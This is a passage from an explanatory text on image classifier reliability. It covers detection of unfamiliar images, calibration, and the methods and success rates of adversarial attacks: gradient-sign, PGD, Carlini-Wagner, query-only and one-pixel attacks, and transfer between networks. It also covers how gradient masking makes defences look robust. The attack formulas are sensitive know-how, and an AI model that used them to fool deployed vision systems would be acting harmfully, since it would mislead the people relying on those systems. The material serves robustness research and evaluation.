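High confidence on unfamiliar images would matter less if familiar images reliably got even higher confidence, since a threshold could then separate the two. A detector gives every image a score, accepts the images above a threshold and rejects the rest. Researchers mostly use two measures of how well a detector works.

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of known-class images accepted against the share of unknown-class images accepted, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen known-class image scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown-class image, so guessing gives 50%. If three known-class images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two unknown-class images score 0.7 and 0.3, the known-class image scores higher in five of the six pairs, and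 the AUROC is 83%.

FPR95 (the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%) is the share of unknown-class images that reach the threshold when it is set so that 95% of known-class images reach it. If 950 of 1,000 known-class images and 580 of 1,000 unknown-class images reach the threshold, FPR95 is 58%.

AUROC and FPR95 can give very different impressions of the same detector. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, report that the top softmax confidence of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has a seemingly good AUROC of 91.3% but a poor FPR95 of 58.3%. AUROC covers all thresholds, including ones that reject most familiar images, while FPR95 depends on the least typical 5% of familiar images.

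Some authors count unknown-class images as the positives. Their FPR95 is the share of known-class images rejected at the threshold that rejects 95% of unknown-class images, so it isn't comparable with the figures above. AUROC is the same either way.

### Detectors based on scores and on distances

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using a classifier's top softmax confidence to detect unfamiliar images. It separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%, and MNIST digits from typeface characters with 85%. Confidence was almost always too high, but it still tended to be lower on unfamiliar images. Researchers have compared other detectors with this maximum-softmax baseline ever since.

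Some later detectors also use the network's scores. ODIN, from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), divides the scores by a constant and alters each image slightly to raise the network's confidence. Both steps help widen the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. The paper reports that FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when 95% of familiar images are accepted, fell from 34.7% to 4.3%.

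The energy score replaces the top confidence with

S(x) = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … ),

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the class scores. A higher value counts as more familiar. For the earlier example with scores of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for eight other classes, S is log 176.5, or 5.17. Now lower every score by 3. The confidence in cat is still 84%, because softmax ignores a change that all scores share, but S drops to 2.17. If unfamiliar images tend to produce low scores across the board, the energy score picks that up and the softmax confidence misses it.

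Another family of detectors uses the features, the numbers the network computes just before the class scores. The Mahalanobis detector averages the features of each class and measures the distance from a new image's features h to the nearest average μ. It measures this distance as (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ), where Σ describes how the features vary within classes, so a deviation counts for less in directions where familiar images vary a lot. The nearest-neighbour detector instead measures the distance from h to the features of the k-th closest training image.

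Distance-based detectors can recognise unfamiliar images even when the highest class score fails to. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained LeNet-5 on only 500 digits and tested it on handwritten characters from other alphabets. Using the highest class score as the detector gave an AUROC of 5.6%, so the unfamiliar characters nearly always scored higher than the digits. The nearest-neighbour distance, computed on the same network's class scores, reached 99.1%.

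### Similar classes and distant images

The most systematic comparison is *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which tested about 40 methods under the same rules. For CIFAR-10, the similar unknown classes come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also contain everyday objects. The distant images are MNIST digits, house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenes. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 2,500 images that overlapped with CIFAR classes. The table gives the AUROC of six detectors, each applied to a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet after standard training. ASH is a score-based method that prunes and rescales the features before computing the scores.

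| Detector | CIFAR-10, similar classes | CIFAR-10, distant images | ImageNet, harder sets | ImageNet, easier sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |

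On CIFAR-10, the 2016 baseline beats ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on both kinds of image, and the energy score performs about as well as the baseline. These results probably differ from ODIN's original result for at least two reasons. Earlier work, including ODIN's, tuned detectors on the test images, whereas Zhang and colleagues used separate images for tuning. They also excluded two image sets used in the ODIN work because obvious artifacts made the images trivial to detect.

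Raina and Schmah tested a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their detector measured how evenly the model's confidence was spread over the classes. Its AUROC was 82.7% for CIFAR-100, 90.8% for house numbers and 95.9% for textures. To catch 95% of the CIFAR-100 images, a user would have to reject 54% of the familiar CIFAR-10 images, compared with 17% to catch the same share of textures.

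A classifier can be worse at rejecting images very unlike its training data than more similar images. Hein and colleagues found that a standard CIFAR-10 network accepted 78% of house numbers and 82% of smoothed noise images at the 95% threshold, compared with 72% of CIFAR-100 images. They then filled half of each training batch with noise images altered to raise the network's confidence, and penalised high confidence on them. This cut acceptance of house numbers to 12% but left acceptance of CIFAR-100 images at 71%, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

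Training on real photographs of other objects helps more with similar classes. One such method, outlier exposure, had an AUROC of 94.8% on similar classes and 96.0% on distant images in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The extra photographs came from 597 ImageNet classes that do not appear in the test. Tiny ImageNet, one of the two test sets of similar classes, also comes from ImageNet, so the result may be somewhat better than it would be elsewhere.

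More recent detectors have made large gains on distant images. Hassan and colleagues multiply the energy score by a factor based on the strongest responses in the network's last feature maps, which the usual averaging step discards. Their best combination, which also caps unusually large features, lowered the FPR95 of ResNet-18 from 58.3% to 13.2% and that of DenseNet-101 from 45.4% to 8.4%. Several other combinations reached about 10%, all on DenseNet-101. These figures are averages over six sets of mostly distant images, including one that Zhang and colleagues excluded because of its artifacts. When the unknown images came from CIFAR-100, the improvement over an earlier method was marginal.

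*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) detects unfamiliar images using the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss's slope changes as the model's parameters change. On CIFAR-10, the largest curvature was about 6 times as high for images from similar but unknown classes as for familiar images, and 17 times as high for much less similar images. But the resulting detector improved average AUROC over earlier methods by only 1.63% and FPR95 by 2.30%.

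### Why the rankings change

The best detector on one benchmark can be among the worst on another. ASH has the lowest AUROC in the table on CIFAR-10 but the highest on ImageNet. The nearest-neighbour detector leads on CIFAR-10 but scores below the baseline on the harder ImageNet sets. Zhang and colleagues found no method that was best on every benchmark, and they attribute this partly to inconsistent testing in earlier work.

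In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) trace much of the variation to how the features are arranged. In a well-trained network, the features of each class tend to bunch tightly around their average, and the averages line up with the weights of the final layer, a pattern called neural collapse. The degree of collapse depends on the architecture, the training method and the number of classes. Detectors that measure the distance to a class average or a decision boundary do better when the collapse is strong, because familiar images then form compact clusters. When the clusters are loose, other detectors, such as those based on gradients, do better.

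The best detector also depends on how much the unknown images differ from the training images. On convolutional networks, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that detectors based on the margin between classes did best when the unknown classes were similar to the training classes, and that detectors based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images grew more distant. Whether images count as distant depends on the measure. House numbers are distant from CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD, but only moderately distant by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's measure, which compares images using a large pretrained model.

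If feature geometry explains the rankings, measuring it should help users choose a detector. A simple predictor fitted on one architecture, VGG-13, shortlisted detectors for another, ResNet-18, without using any unknown-class images. Compared with always using the best single detector, this cut the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55 to 80%. However, the shortfall was calculated for the best detector on each shortlist, so a user would still have to choose among several.

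### When unknown images are rare

A detector's alarms are less useful when unknown images are rare, and AUROC and FPR95 don't reflect this. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are unknown, and a detector has the same 58% FPR95 as the ResNet-18 baseline. It rejects 42 of the 100 unknown images, but also 5% of the 9,900 known images, which is 495. So 92% of its 537 alarms are false.

A detector with an FPR95 of 13% would catch 87 of the 100 unknown images and accept only 13, a big improvement, but 85% of its alarms would still be false. Even a detector that caught all 100 would have 83% false alarms, because the threshold also rejects 495 known images. For only half of the alarms to be false, a perfect detector would have to reject only about 1% of known images. With a real detector, a more lenient threshold also lets more unknown images through.

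Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the top confidence also separates correct from incorrect answers on known classes, with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10. Some of the 495 false alarms are therefore useful, because they reject images the classifier would have labeled wrongly.

### Calibration under shift

On shifted images the network should still answer, but with a confidence that reflects its lower accuracy. The usual measure of how well confidence matches accuracy is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is computed by grouping images by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps weighted by group size. If 600 images have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and another 400 have 70% and 60%, the ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points. A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. For example, one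 that gave every CIFAR-10 image a 10% probability for each class would have an ECE of zero, because its accuracy would also be 10%.

Temperature scaling can improve calibration with little computation. It divides all scores by a constant T, chosen on held-out familiar images. With T = 2, the 84% confidence in cat from the earlier example falls to 49%, and cat is still the top prediction.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether such corrections still work when the images change. They applied 16 types of corruption at five intensities to CIFAR-10 images and measured the ECE of ResNet-20 networks. Temperature scaling kept ECE low under weak corruption, but ECE rose significantly as the corruption got stronger, because the constant that suits familiar images is too small once accuracy has dropped. Averaging the confidences of ten separately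 trained networks worked better under strong corruption, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help, so the improvement didn't come simply from having more parameters.

Good calibration on familiar images also doesn't guarantee good detection of unfamiliar ones. In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) compared ten established methods with a simpler one of their own. Their method compares each image's features with a learned prototype for each class, then applies temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, its ECE was 1.0 percentage point, against 4.4 to 10.2 for the others, but its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs was only 80.2%.

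### Confident errors that go unflagged

The most harmful errors for a user are wrong answers with high confidence, which Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier call silent failures. A system that automatically accepts confident answers will pass them on. The misclassified image can belong to an unknown class or a known one, and the best detector for one case is often not the best for the other. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple scores based on the softmax confidences flagged misclassified images of known classes better than the more elaborate detectors did.

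*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) explains why those simple scores still miss some errors. Confidence is a single number, so to a first approximation, only one direction of change in a given image's features affects it. In one network with 768 features, that leaves 767 directions in which an image can be unusual without changing its confidence. Feature distances respond to these directions, but on their own they flag wrong answers less well than confidence does, and most of what they measure duplicates confidence.

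Shin and Kim therefore combined confidence with a distance that compares each image only with training images of the predicted class and leaves out the main directions separating the classes. The combination did at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests on ImageNet networks, which are larger than the classifiers discussed here. The gains were smallest where confidence already worked well. AUROC rose by 0.42 points in one version of a network, but by only 0.08 points in another version whose confidence ranked its errors better.

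These figures don't account for someone deliberately searching for confident errors. Hein and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 test images to make their network fail, allowing changes up to about three times the usual ℓ∞ limit. The network's average confidence was 95% on the originals and rounded to 100% on the altered images. When confidence was used to detect the altered images, the AUROC was 3.4%, which means the network was nearly always more confident on an altered image than on an original.

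## How are adversarial images made, and how often do they succeed?

An attack that takes 20 small steps along the gradient of the loss reduces the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks with standard training to between 0.8 and 3.5%. AutoAttack reduces it to 0.0%. Both attacks change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, the usual limit. Random noise rarely has the same effect, even when it is five times as large as the change made by a successful attack. Attackers who can't see inside a network can query it thousands of times, or attack a similar network and reuse the resulting images.

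### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a wrong label of their choice. For an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a wrong label l, they wanted the smallest change r for which the network labels x + r as l and all pixels stay in range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised

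c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

instead. The loss is low when the network is confident in l, and the constant c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. They varied c until the result was a small change that still produced the label l.

The search succeeded on every image tried, in every network. AlexNet labelled a random selection of ImageNet photographs as ostriches after changes that are hard to see. On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each had a test error of 1.64%. The changes that made it misclassify every digit averaged 0.058 per pixel (root mean square), or about 15 of the 255 steps in pixel brightness.

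The effect does not require a deep network. Fooling a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, took a change of about the same size, 0.062. A heavy penalty on large weights raised this to 0.14 but also raised the classifier's test error from 7.4% to 20%.

### One gradient step

The search by Szegedy and colleagues was slow because it solved an optimisation problem for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

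x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the pixels, y is the correct label, and sign turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1. If three entries are 0.002, −0.5 and 0.03 and ε is 8/255, the three colour values move by +8, −8 and +8 steps. The size of an entry doesn't matter because the ℓ∞ budget lets every value move by the full ε independently. For a linear classifier with two classes, no other change within the budget raises the loss more. For a deep network, the step only approximates the change that raises the loss most, because the gradient changes as the pixels change.

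The table gives the error rates that Goodfellow and colleagues measured. In a maxout network, each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

| Network | Test set | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
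| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1, on rescaled pixels | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The MNIST budget is large (64 of the 255 steps), but the digits are almost purely black and white, so people can still read them. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to pixels rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it isn't comparable with 8/255.

The maxout networks gave their wrong answers with nearly full confidence. The radial basis function network was also wrong on more than half of the images, but its confidence fell from an average of 61% on clean digits to 1.2% on its errors, so a user could have set those images aside. (Its outputs don't have to add up to 100%.) But this design is hard to train on more demanding tasks, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not get deeper versions to fit even the training data well.

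Averaging several networks helped very little. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of the digits when the attack used the whole ensemble's gradient, and 87.9% when it used only one member's gradient.

### Aligned changes and random noise

A linear score shows how such small changes can add up. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 raises each value that has a positive weight and lowers each value that has a negative one. All the contributions then have the same sign, and the score moves by

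3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

If the signs of the changes are random instead, most contributions cancel, and the typical movement grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

The aligned change shifts the score about 55 times as far as a typical random change, without changing any pixel by more. If the score is the lead of "cat" over "dog", the attacker can overturn any lead below 0.96, while random changes typically overturn only leads of a few hundredths. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it is 28 for an MNIST digit and 388 for a colour photograph of 224×224 pixels.

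Real networks show the same contrast, although they are not linear. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise to MNIST digits. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times the size of their adversarial changes, and made the digits almost unreadable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, compared adversarial changes with random ones. They split CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs into two-class problems, such as airplane against cat in CIFAR-10, and trained a separate convolutional network on each. For each image, they used a gradient-based attack to find a small change that altered the network's label, and measured the change's length in the ℓ2 norm. They then drew 2,000 random changes up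 to 2, 5 or 10 times as long, and counted the image as failing if any of them altered the label. They also tested two pretrained ImageNet networks with 1,000 classes.

The table's noise columns give the share of attackable images that failed. All figures are for test images, and those for the three smaller datasets are medians over several pairs of classes.

| Dataset and network | Inputs per image | Clean accuracy | Attack succeeds | Noise, 2× | Noise, 5× | Noise, 10× |
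|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, pretrained ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, pretrained VGG19 | 150,528 | 66.5% | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

Each image was tested with 2,000 random draws of noise and counted as a failure if any draw caused an error, so the noise figures are higher than the failure rate for a single draw. On CIFAR-10, 40.6% of images failed when the noise was ten times the length of the attack. If all images were equally sensitive, that would be about one failure in 3,800 draws.

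Sutton and colleagues proved that for a point near a locally flat boundary between two classes, the chance that a random change crosses the boundary shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs grows. As this predicts, the ImageNet networks, which have by far the most inputs, resisted noise best. But flat boundaries can't fully explain the results. Suppose the boundary is flat and the attack takes the shortest path to it, of length d. A random change of length 10d typically moves a CIFAR-10 image only 10d/√3,072, or 0.18d, towards or away from the boundary. Crossing it would take 5.5 times that movement, which happens about once in 66 million draws. With 2,000 draws per image, about 0.003% of images would fail, but 40.6% did. The boundaries near many images must therefore be curved or lie on several sides, or the attack must often have missed the shortest path.

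Rotations and shifts have only three dimensions (one angle and two distances), so random trials can cover them fairly well. This helps explain why just ten random trials per image lowered accuracy so much in the experiments by Engstrom and colleagues. Random trials reveal very little about the worst case when thousands of pixel values can vary independently.

Training on random noise does little to protect against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on images of digits with every pixel randomly moved up or down by 0.25, the most the attack could change it. The network's error rate under the one-step attack was 86.2%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise. Sutton and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that even large noise during training did not significantly reduce vulnerability and greatly lowered accuracy on clean images.

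### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient step and recomputes the gradient each time, so it can follow a loss that curves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the following version:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the image x.
2. Take a step of size α in the direction of the gradient's signs: x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)).
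3. Project the result back into the budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means resetting any value more than ε away from the original to the nearest allowed value. Values must also stay between black and white.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

For a colour value of 100 and a budget of 8 steps, the allowed range is 92 to 108. If α is 2, the random start is 105 and the gradient is positive twice, the value goes to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts to 108. If the gradient then turns negative, the value goes back to 106, a kind of correction the one-step method cannot make.

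Mądry and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 networks with standard training, a ResNet and a version with layers ten times as wide. The budget was 8/255, and each PGD step was 2/255. The table shows the networks' accuracy under attack.

| Network | Clean images | One step | One step, random start | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
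| Wide ResNet | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |

These networks appear to survive about 30% of attacks when tested with the one-step method alone, but they survive almost none after seven steps. Croce and colleagues list a WRN-28-10 with standard training that has 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under AutoAttack, which includes two versions of PGD. The 98 defended networks that Bunzel collected average 53.44% robust accuracy at the same budget.

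Because PGD starts from a random point, researchers can run it many times to check whether it misses much worse changes. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, but their losses were very similar. This suggests that a single image has many different damaging changes around it, and that one run usually finds one about as bad as those from other runs. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out rare, isolated changes that are far worse.

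### The smallest change

PGD tests whether a network fails within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the original problem of finding the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. For the ℓ2 norm, their attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · g(x′), with x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and

g(x′) = max(largest score of any other class − score of t, −κ).

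The first term keeps the altered image x′ close to the original, and the second raises the score of t until it leads. With κ = 0, the second term stops raising the score once it equals that of the best other class. With a larger κ, t must lead by a wider margin, which produces a larger change to the image and a more confident error. The search adjusts w instead of the pixels. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, x′ always lies between 0 and 1, so the search needs no clipping.

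The function g uses the class scores instead of the standard loss that Szegedy and colleagues used. When a network is very confident in the correct answer, small changes to the image barely affect the softmax confidences. Carlini and Wagner found that the average gradient was about a millionth at the original image and about a half at the nearest adversarial one. The constant c therefore has to be enormous for the search to start, but then the size of the change has little effect on the search, which overshoots. The class scores change much more evenly between the two images.

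The attack uses binary search to find the smallest c that works, because a larger c changes the image more than necessary and a smaller one gives the wrong label too little weight for the attack to succeed. When comparing versions of the attack, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per image and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each. They then rounded every pixel to a value that an image file can store.

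They attacked an MNIST network with 99.5% accuracy on unaltered images and a CIFAR-10 network with 80%, using 1,000 test images from each dataset. For every image, the attack made the network give the label they had chosen. The average sizes of the changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1, were as follows:

| Test set and norm | Randomly chosen wrong label | Hardest wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
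| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.013 | 0.019 |

On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ changes correspond to about 3 steps out of 255 for a random label and 5 for the hardest one. The usual budget of 8 steps is therefore more than enough, on average, to make the classifier assign a picture to any of the other nine classes. The one-step method is much worse at producing a particular label. Even with no limit on ε, it reached a random wrong label for only 51% of the CIFAR-10 images and the hardest one for 1%. Taking many small steps instead raised the success rate to 100%, with changes only slightly larger than Carlini and Wagner's.

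Such success rates are typical of networks with standard training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) reports 100% for both the repeated gradient sign method and the Carlini-Wagner attack on 11 networks (four for MNIST, four for CIFAR and three for ImageNet). When an attack can change an image as much as it needs to, the size of the change is a better measure of robustness than the success rate.

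### Attacks that only query the network

All the attacks described so far use gradients, which an attacker can compute only with access to the network's parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the output. One random change to all the pixels will almost certainly fail, as the noise experiments show. But an attacker who tries many random changes and keeps the helpful ones can gradually build up an aligned change.

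*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that changes a randomly placed square of pixels at each step and keeps the total change at the maximum allowed. The attack keeps the new image if it brings the network closer to an error. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule, as *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes. On ImageNet, Square Attack needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier ℓ∞ attack of its kind. In some tests it beat attacks that use gradients, and it is now one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

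Square Attack needs the network's scores or confidences, but other attacks, such as HopSkipJump, need only the predicted label. HopSkipJump uses a binary search to find a point close to the boundary between two labels and estimates the direction of the gradient there, according to *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022).

The most restricted version of these attacks changes a single pixel. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) describe each candidate change by five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The attack starts with 400 random candidates and combines them to create 400 new ones in each round. A new candidate replaces its predecessor if it lowers the network's confidence in the correct class more. The attack stops after at most 100 rounds,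 so it tests at most about 40,000 of the 17 billion possible one-pixel changes to a CIFAR-10 image.

This attack succeeded on 22.6%, 35.2% or 31.4% of 500 correctly classified images from the standard CIFAR-10 test set, depending on the network. The average confidence in the wrong label was between 54% and 60%, far lower than in the gradient attacks by Goodfellow and colleagues. The paper's better-known figure of 68% comes from a Kaggle competition's version of the test set, which contains rotated, blurred and otherwise damaged images. That experiment also included images that the network misclassified before the attack. An earlier search attack that changes about 30 of the 1,024 pixels succeeded on 98% of images for two of the network designs.

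One-pixel attacks exceed both of the usual budgets, even though they leave every other pixel unchanged. On the Kaggle images, the successful attacks moved the pixel's colour values by an average of 123 to 145 steps, depending on the network. That is far above the ℓ∞ limit of 8 and corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of at least 0.8, against the usual limit of 0.5. Robust accuracy at the usual budgets therefore doesn't directly measure how well a network resists one-pixel attacks.

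### Attacking one network with images made for another

An attacker may not need to query the target network, because an adversarial image made for one network often fools others. Researchers measure this transfer by attacking a source network, showing the altered images to a separately trained target network, and counting the target's errors. The count means little without the target's error rates on clean images and on images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial change.

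Szegedy and colleagues divided the MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which differed in size, on one half and network C, which had the same design as A, on the other. All three misclassified about 2% of clean test digits. They then altered the test digits just enough for A to misclassify every one.

| Size of the change | Errors of B | Errors of C | Errors under random noise of the same size |
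|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest that fools A (0.06) | 26.2% | 5.9% | 2 to 3% |
| Enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% | 2 to 3% |

The smallest changes transfer poorly because they move an image just past A's boundary, and the boundaries of B and C are in slightly different places. Larger changes in the same direction transfer well, even to a network that shares no training images with A. Transfer also depends on which network the changes were made to fool. The smallest changes that fooled B caused only 6.25% errors in A.

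Different classifiers also often make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit made for the maxout network, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues tested transfer at the standard budget of 8/255, using separately trained networks of their two designs. The table shows the target's remaining accuracy, so a low figure means the attack transferred well.

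| Source | Target | One step | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | ResNet | 32.9% | 6.6% |
| ResNet | Wide ResNet | 34.9% | 10.9% |
| Wide ResNet | ResNet | 27.6% | 1.4% |
| Wide ResNet | Wide ResNet | 21.3% | 0.0% |

Transferred PGD images did far more damage than a one-step attack on the target itself, which left accuracy at 27.5% or 32.7%. Between two wide networks, transfer reduced accuracy to 0.0%, while a direct PGD attack with the same number of steps left 4.1%, so the direct attack must have missed some damaging changes. The transferred images stay within the same perturbation limit, so they count fully against the target's robust accuracy, which is probably about zero for wide networks of this kind.

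These conditions favour the attacker because the source and target networks had related designs and the same kind of training. Mądry and colleagues chose similar networks because they expected attacks to transfer best between them. Standard networks correctly classified 72 to 80% of the PGD images made using a source network trained to resist attacks.

An attacker can improve transfer by making the source network give the wrong label with high confidence. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, the attacker does this by raising κ. Carlini and Wagner also cite earlier work in which attackers without a ready-made source network trained a substitute using only queries to the target, used the substitute's gradients to make adversarial images, and transferred those images to the target.

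## How can a robustness test mislead?

A robustness test based on attacks can make a network look far more robust than it is. In two audits, from 2018 and 2020, independent researchers attacked 22 published defences and fully or partly broke 20 of them. The accuracy of some defended networks under attack fell from about 50% to almost zero. A standard set of attacks now catches many such overestimates, but at least one defence that did well against it later lost most of its apparent robustness. Only a mathematical proof can show that no untried attack would succeed, and proofs are hard to obtain except for small networks and small changes to the image.

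A successful attack is easy to verify by running the altered image through the network, checking that the label is wrong and measuring the size of the change. When an attack fails, either no change within the allowed size causes an error, or one does and the attack missed it. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

### Gradient masking

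Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so a network can appear robust just because its gradient is useless to the attacker. Researchers call this gradient masking.

A single multiplication can cause it. Take the earlier picture with scores of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for eight other classes, and multiply every score by 100. The network gives every image the same label as before, so it is exactly as easy to fool. But softmax now gives dog a confidence of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero, and cat a confidence of exactly 100%. The gradient of the loss is

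(p_cat − 1) · ∇z_cat + p_dog · ∇z_dog + … ,

where p is a confidence and ∇z is the gradient of a score. Every factor in front of a ∇z is now zero. The attack has no direction to follow, so the image stays where it started and the network appears to resist.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 network that would seem about twice as robust as it is to anyone who ran only a standard attack. Its accuracy was 81.3% on unmodified images, 79.7% under a gradient attack on the standard loss, and 40.2% under a combination of four attacks. The network's makers were not misled in this way, since they reported 43.2%.

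Defences can spoil the gradient in other ways, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed a remedy for each:

- Some defences round the pixel values or clean the image with an operation that has no useful slope. The attacker runs the defence as usual but swaps in a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the cleaned image looks much like the original, the attacker can simply pretend that the cleaning step does nothing.
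- Some defences resize the image or switch off parts of the network at random, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. The attacker averages it over many runs.
- Some defences put the image through a long optimisation loop before classifying it, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes on the way back. The attacker searches only among images that the loop would leave alone.

### Two audits of published defences

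Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against an attacker who knows the network completely, but none had a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The two that held up were forms of adversarial training, which means training on attacked images.

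After 2018, most researchers began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence, but the tests could still mislead. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 recent defences from leading conferences, one of them for speech recognition, and circumvented them all. The makers of nearly all these defences had already tested them with adaptive attacks. The table gives examples from both audits, all on CIFAR-10. The budget is about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01.

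| Defence | How it works | Audit | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | 2018 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest values in each layer | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
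| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks trained on different yes-or-no tasks | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ in their wrong answers | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Blends the image with others and averages the scores | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |
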